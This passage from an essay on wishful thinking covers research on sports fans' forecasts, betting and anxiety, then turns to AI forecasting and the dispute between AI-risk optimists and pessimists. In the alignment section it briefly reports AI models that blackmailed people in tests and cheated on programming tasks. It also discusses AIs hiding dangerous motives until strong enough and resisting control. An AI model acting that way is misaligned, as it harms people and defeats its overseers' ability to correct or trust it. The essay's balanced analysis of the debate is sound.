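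Evidence also limited what people expected. Participants who saw a real poll with a large Labour lead raised their estimates of Labour's chances and lowered those of the Conservatives. They changed their estimates more when an expert's comment supported the poll, and hardly at all when an expert questioned it.

### Football fans and their bets

Voters get little practice at predicting elections because elections are rare, whereas football fans see results every week. In *Hope over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected forecasts from fans of the US National Football League in each week of the 2008 season and paid them for accuracy. Fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers used differences in matchups and in how much people liked the teams to separate the effect of desire from other sources of optimism,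 and concluded that desire was partly responsible.

People choose or inherit their teams, so this evidence is less conclusive than it would be if teams were assigned at random. But the bias lasted through a whole season of results, which ignorance doesn't explain well. The researchers could also compare the forecasts with what happened, which isn't possible with only a correlation between votes and expectations.

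In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) tested whether the pay had been too low for fans to take the forecasts seriously. They asked fans to predict the winner of a single game and promised either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. About half the fans predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the others predicted a game between two teams they had no feelings about. Even for $50, fans were much more likely than neutral forecasters to pick the fans' team. Many fans' answers to follow-up questions also suggested that they believed their predictions.

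However, $50 for a correct prediction is a weaker incentive than it looks. A fan who thinks her team has a 45% chance of winning gives up only $5 on average by picking it, because she has a 45% chance of the $50 instead of 55%. She might pay that much for the pleasure of backing her team. Predictions of lopsided games are a better test of what fans believe, because picking the likely loser costs more. If she gave her team only a 20% chance, picking it would cost her $30 on average.

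Bets have the same problem. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, offered people bets against the teams and presidential candidates they supported. Such a bet works like insurance, because it pays out when the supporter is disappointed. In two studies, more than 45% of college sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid them a real $5 if their team lost.

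Optimism can hardly explain this, because the bet cost nothing and anyone who saw even a small chance of defeat stood to gain by taking it. Morewedge and colleagues found that fans refused because betting against their team would feel disloyal and reveal something unwelcome about themselves. Fans accepted similar bets when loyalty was not involved, and were more willing to bet against their team when the payoff was larger. A fan who bets on her own team may also be expressing loyalty, in which case the size of her bet is a poor measure of how likely she thinks they are to win.

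### Optimal expectations

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Brunnermeier and Parker argue that people keep thinking wishfully, despite the bad decisions that result, because they enjoy looking forward to good things and enjoy it more if they think those things likely. But people also act on their beliefs, so someone who overrates an investment will put too much money into it. In the model, a person holds the beliefs that give her the highest average well-being over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and the results of her decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker claim that her beliefs come out as if she had calculated this, though she need not have.

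A little optimism is nearly always worthwhile in this model, because small errors cost very little. An investor who puts slightly too much into shares is still close to the best choice, and near the best choice the results hardly change. The damage grows faster than the error does. As an invented example, suppose that each percentage point of overestimation gives someone 10 cents' worth of pleasure, and costs her, through worse decisions, 1 cent times the square of the error in points:

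| Overestimate | Pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 cents | 1 cent | 9 cents |
| 5 points | 50 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 10 points | 100 cents | 100 cents | 0 cents |

The best overestimate is 5 points. If the penalty for error doubled, it would fall to 2.5, so the model predicts that accuracy incentives will reduce wishful thinking. More strangely, it also implies that when no decision depends on a belief, error carries no penalty and the person should be certain of the best possible outcome. Card players who stand to win a prize but still report the true odds do not fit this prediction. The basic model leaves out disappointment, which might restrain their optimism. In the 2008 election study, people whose expectations had risen were more disappointed by a loss, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly those people had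 preferred the candidate.

Mayraz (2011) tested the prediction about incentives in *Wishful Thinking*. Participants looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Some were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and others were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers, and a larger accuracy bonus did not reduce the difference.

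This is stronger evidence of a desirability bias than the election surveys offer, because the experimenter decided which outcome each participant wanted. Hedging would, if anything, have hidden the effect, since a farmer who wanted to protect herself against a low price could have predicted one and collected the bonus if it came. The result counts against Brunnermeier and Parker's trade-off, though a defender could reply that the bonuses were too small to matter.

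Engelmann, Lebreton, Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied fear rather than pleasant anticipation in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In five experiments, 1,714 people identified patterns, for example by saying which way a set of stripes tilted. Some patterns meant that they might get an electric shock or lose money. Their answers could not prevent this, and they earned money for answering correctly, so the only benefit of wrongly believing they were safe was comfort. They were less likely to identify a pattern correctly if it meant a possible shock or loss.

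The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to make out. Brunnermeier and Parker's basic model does not explain this, since it lets people believe almost anything that is not known to be impossible, however clear the evidence. People seem to need some ambiguity before they can persuade themselves. Higher pay for accuracy reduced the bias only in tasks where more effort made the pattern clearer. The model implies that higher pay should help in both kinds of task, because a false belief then loses more money. These results suggest that higher pay helps by getting people to look harder. That may also be why a larger bonus did not help Mayraz's participants, who could study a price chart for as long as they liked without learning the future price.

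When the patterns signalled possible monetary gains instead of losses, the bias disappeared. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions are an important cause of wishful thinking. This fits the idea that people adjust their beliefs to feel better now, but not the emphasis on enjoying good prospects. Yet Mayraz's farmers and bakers were playing for gains, and so were the students who won candy bars when their basketball team won. The task may explain the difference, because people can check a striped pattern on a screen but can't yet check a future price or the result of an unfinished game, which may make wishful thinking easier. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of task using the same prizes, so this is a guess.

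## Artificial intelligence: forecasts, and charges between optimists and pessimists

Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out whether the forecast was right, while a football fan finds out within a week. The AI forecaster also usually cares a great deal about the outcome. Wishes could therefore easily influence the forecast, and it is hard to tell whether they did.

### The record of forecasts

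In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from being able to do so. His error may have come from extrapolating from the quick successes of the first AI programs rather than from wishful thinking.

A more specific suspicion is that people predict marvellous technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, turned this into the "Maes–Garreau law", though he reports that nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

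*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. For 55 of them, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is close to chance, since any ten-year window would contain 20% of predictions spread evenly over fifty years. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the number of years until the predicted date, and reads this as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly affect these predictions.

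It is evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking. Someone who longs to see human-level AI should be pleased with any date before her death, and more pleased with an earlier one. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. This would be a better test, but it would still measure only a correlation between preference and expectation, since promising results could make a researcher more hopeful about both the date and the consequences.

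Armstrong and Sotala did find weak evidence of another pattern, a cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead. That range included 34% of the 62 expert predictions of human-level AI and 39% of the 33 non-expert ones. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass her during her career. If so, she wants credit, which is different from wanting AI to arrive. The similarity between experts and non-experts is less informative than it looks, because about ten predictions seem to be mislabeled, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

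Forecasters have also expected too little. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting, for a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

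| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Result on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In the same tournament, forecasters made the opposite error about green technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Because the scores don't measure what the forecasters wanted, they aren't enough to attribute the experts' hydrogen error to wishful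 thinking or their better AI forecasts to foresight.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey comparing the expectations of people who build AI with those of the public. It found that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of these staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

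Wishful thinking could explain this difference, since Anthropic's staff stand to gain professionally and often financially from rapid progress, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Staff may have been extrapolating from what they saw every day. People who already expected AI to advance quickly were also more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic.

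Junghwan Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the survey, reports details that complicate the comparison. The 10,980 US adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, and they could answer "don't know", while the 1,334 staff could only skip a question. When the pollsters repeated the survey with other US adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%. These details can hardly explain a gap of 52 percentage points. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about its future. Wishes could affect forecasts more than judgments of current abilities, but so could different experiences of how fast AI has been improving.

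Staff did not simply expect pleasant outcomes, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. We can't tell from the gap which group is biased, if either is, and we won't know until 2030 which was closer to the truth about scientific discoveries. A better test would be to randomly give some people a financial stake in fast AI progress and others a stake in slow progress, much as Mayraz did with wheat prices, and see whether their expectations diverge.

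### The charge against optimists

The fiercest dispute is about alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its makers intend. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), and that building one with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, they try to explain why intelligent people are working to build one anyway.

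Yudkowsky and Soares begin with money and status. A researcher may think that other companies will build superintelligence whether or not she joins in, and joining brings a huge salary, respect and perhaps a share of the winners' power. They think these incentives explain some of what is happening, but that people who rely entirely on this explanation are "somewhat overdoing things". They put more weight on a culture that has got used to extreme risks, on optimism bias, and on attachment to exciting ideas that nobody can yet test. They compare the situation to that of a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' specific warnings, and puts the chance of trouble at 20% at worst.

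They call the contractor's mistake the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time, cost and difficulty of a project. It is a form of overoptimism, but it need not come from a wish. Another cause they mention, that people who overestimate their chances are more likely to found companies, need not involve wishes either. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success, and a hundred engineers estimate this chance with random errors that average out to zero. If only those who put it at 70% or more start companies, every founder will be overoptimistic, even though nobody's wishes affected the estimates.

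The heads of AI companies don't seem to have wished the danger away. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called himself "relatively an optimist" but gave a 25% chance that things would go "really really badly". Yudkowsky and Soares say people offer numbers like 20% when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anyone. That may be true of some executives, but an accusation is very hard to test when it fits both people who deny a danger and people who admit a 25% chance of it.

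Other critics question the plans themselves. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead over competitors for alignment research. CA23 objects that this lead will probably be less than a month.

### A puzzle game

One informal exercise comes closer to showing the suspected bias directly. Raemon, who writes about reasoning on the forum LessWrong, describes it in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024). He asked three junior alignment researchers to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before making a move, although players normally learn a level's rules by experimenting. Each researcher decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then put the chance that it was true at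 about 70%. All three were wrong. They tried twice more with new assumptions, still giving odds of about 70% (one went down to 60%), and were wrong each time.

If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true and the attempts were independent, all nine would fail only about once in 50,000 times. The researchers were clearly overconfident, but it is much less clear that they were wishful, because Raemon didn't vary how much they wanted an assumption to be true.

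The researchers also had a decent reason to believe their assumptions. The game's designers made every level solvable, so if a level is impossible unless an assumption holds, the assumption must hold. The researchers' mistake was to think they had ruled out every other solution. Nobody has guaranteed that the alignment problem is solvable, so applying the same reasoning to it would be an argument from desire: "we are doomed unless this is true, so it is probably true". Raemon worries that researchers reason this way about alignment, but we can't learn from the game how often they do.

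A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, seemed to do better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another had given his failed plan suitably low odds. A third gave himself about a 50% chance on each of three attempts and was surprised by his errors every time. Either experience or pessimism could explain the improvement. Raemon notes that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most of reality, but also give clear feedback, which long research projects often don't.

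### The optimists' evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded an AI company, and critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that OpenAI's language models became much easier to control and better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because the company released them, watched for problems and fixed them. They add that millions of people use such systems every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

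Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs have alien drives, citing models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is rare and resembles human misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because companies trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies of planning to poison the office, since any good behaviour could be explained away in the same manner.

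The two sides disagree most sharply about whether experience with weak AI will carry over to AI that could defeat us. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will have to get alignment right on the first try, since a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would succeed. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, which would let engineers find and correct mistakes. The GPT models' good record supports Barnett and colleagues if there is such a period, but it is much less reassuring if dangerous motives stay hidden until an AI is strong enough to act on them. Knowing that Barnett and colleagues have a company to run doesn't help settle this, and dismissing their argument for that reason would be what Lewis called Bulverism.

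### The charge against pessimists

Pessimists face similar accusations. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a well-known one in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. In Andreessen's version, the "Baptists" sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while the "bootleggers" profit from the fear, including people who receive salaries or grants to spread it. He also suggested that some AI researchers exaggerate the danger to make their work look important, and he likened the AI-risk movement to an apocalyptic cult.

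In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened governments into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than science because nobody can test it, but they warn against dismissing the two as religious leaders. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* likewise attacks the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which it describes as a chain of thought experiments and unexamined premises.

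Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everyone, so a desirability bias would make people expect it less. Anyone who accuses pessimists of believing what suits them therefore needs to identify another motive for holding or voicing the belief. Possible motives include importance, friends and funding. Another is the wish to be proved right, though smaller failures, such as an AI that deceives its makers, could satisfy that wish in a pessimist who still dreads human extinction.

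Yudkowsky and Soares have some first-hand experience of these rewards. They suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world. But they say that people who sincerely expected disaster, and called it unacceptable, got little sympathy and a lot of puzzled looks. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," Yudkowsky told a reporter in Albergotti (2025), *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. Yudkowsky and Soares are interested parties, and the rewards may have changed since, but social pressure has plausibly worked in both directions.

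### When high stakes raise the estimate

A better psychological case for suspecting that pessimists overestimate the danger doesn't assume that they want anything bad. Vosgerau (2010), in *How Prevalent Is Wishful Thinking?*, proposed that having a stake in an outcome makes people agitated, and that they mistake this agitation for a sign that the outcome is likely. In his experiments, stakes could raise estimates of bad outcomes as well as good ones. If he is right, a person who dreads an AI catastrophe and one who longs for a cure for cancer might each overestimate the chance of that outcome.

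In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed people a clear visual display of an event's probability. When someone could control the event, people judged it more likely if it would be extremely bad than if it would be fairly neutral. Harris and colleagues argue that this need not mean fear distorts belief. Underestimating a serious danger is often worse than overestimating it, so someone unsure of the probability may sensibly give a high estimate.

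A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of an accident is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, her best single estimate is 10%. If each percentage point of underestimation is three times as bad as a point of overestimation, she should report a figure that has a three-in-four chance of being high enough, which is 15%. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, so a listener who took the 15% as her neutral estimate would overestimate the danger, and would overestimate it further if he added his own safety margin.

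We can't tell from either finding how much, if at all, dread raises estimates of AI catastrophe. Fear can also have the opposite effect, since participants in Engelmann and colleagues' study were less likely to recognise patterns that signalled a possible shock.

### Testing both charges

Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe, including pessimists, so a desirability bias based on that wish alone doesn't easily explain why some people are optimistic about alignment. One could argue that people who build AI want safety more, or want to believe that their own work is harmless. Anyone who argues this has to show that these extra motives changed the builders' estimates.

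Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with users in 159 countries, found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same people rather than dividing them into optimists and pessimists. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* describes another survey, in which 48% of respondents named curing diseases among their biggest hopes for AI, while 64% worried that it would eliminate jobs. Both optimists and pessimists can also have a financial stake in AI. Anthropic grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and is now a public company worth over $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

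Unlike people who bet on cards, both sides also have some influence on the outcome. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, says Anthropic controls some outcomes directly and needs partners for others. If determination leads a company to do better safety research, its optimism is partly justified, like that of the runner who trains harder.

Pessimists hope to prevent the catastrophe they forecast. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that the situation "is not hopeless" because people can still prevent superintelligence. If governments banned it and no catastrophe followed, that would not show the forecast was wrong, because the forecast was only about what would happen if someone built superintelligence.

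Track records have not settled the dispute so far. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that people's view of the company depends largely on how hard they think the safety problems are. In this view, Anthropic looks good if the problems are difficult but its methods can solve them, while the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

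That is a question about AI, and outsiders can investigate at least parts of it. Companies publish some of their reasoning, and others can check it, as one can check Lewis's bank accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. When a company withholds its evidence and asks for trust, its motives matter more, just as they do with an expert who badly wants a bridge to pass inspection.
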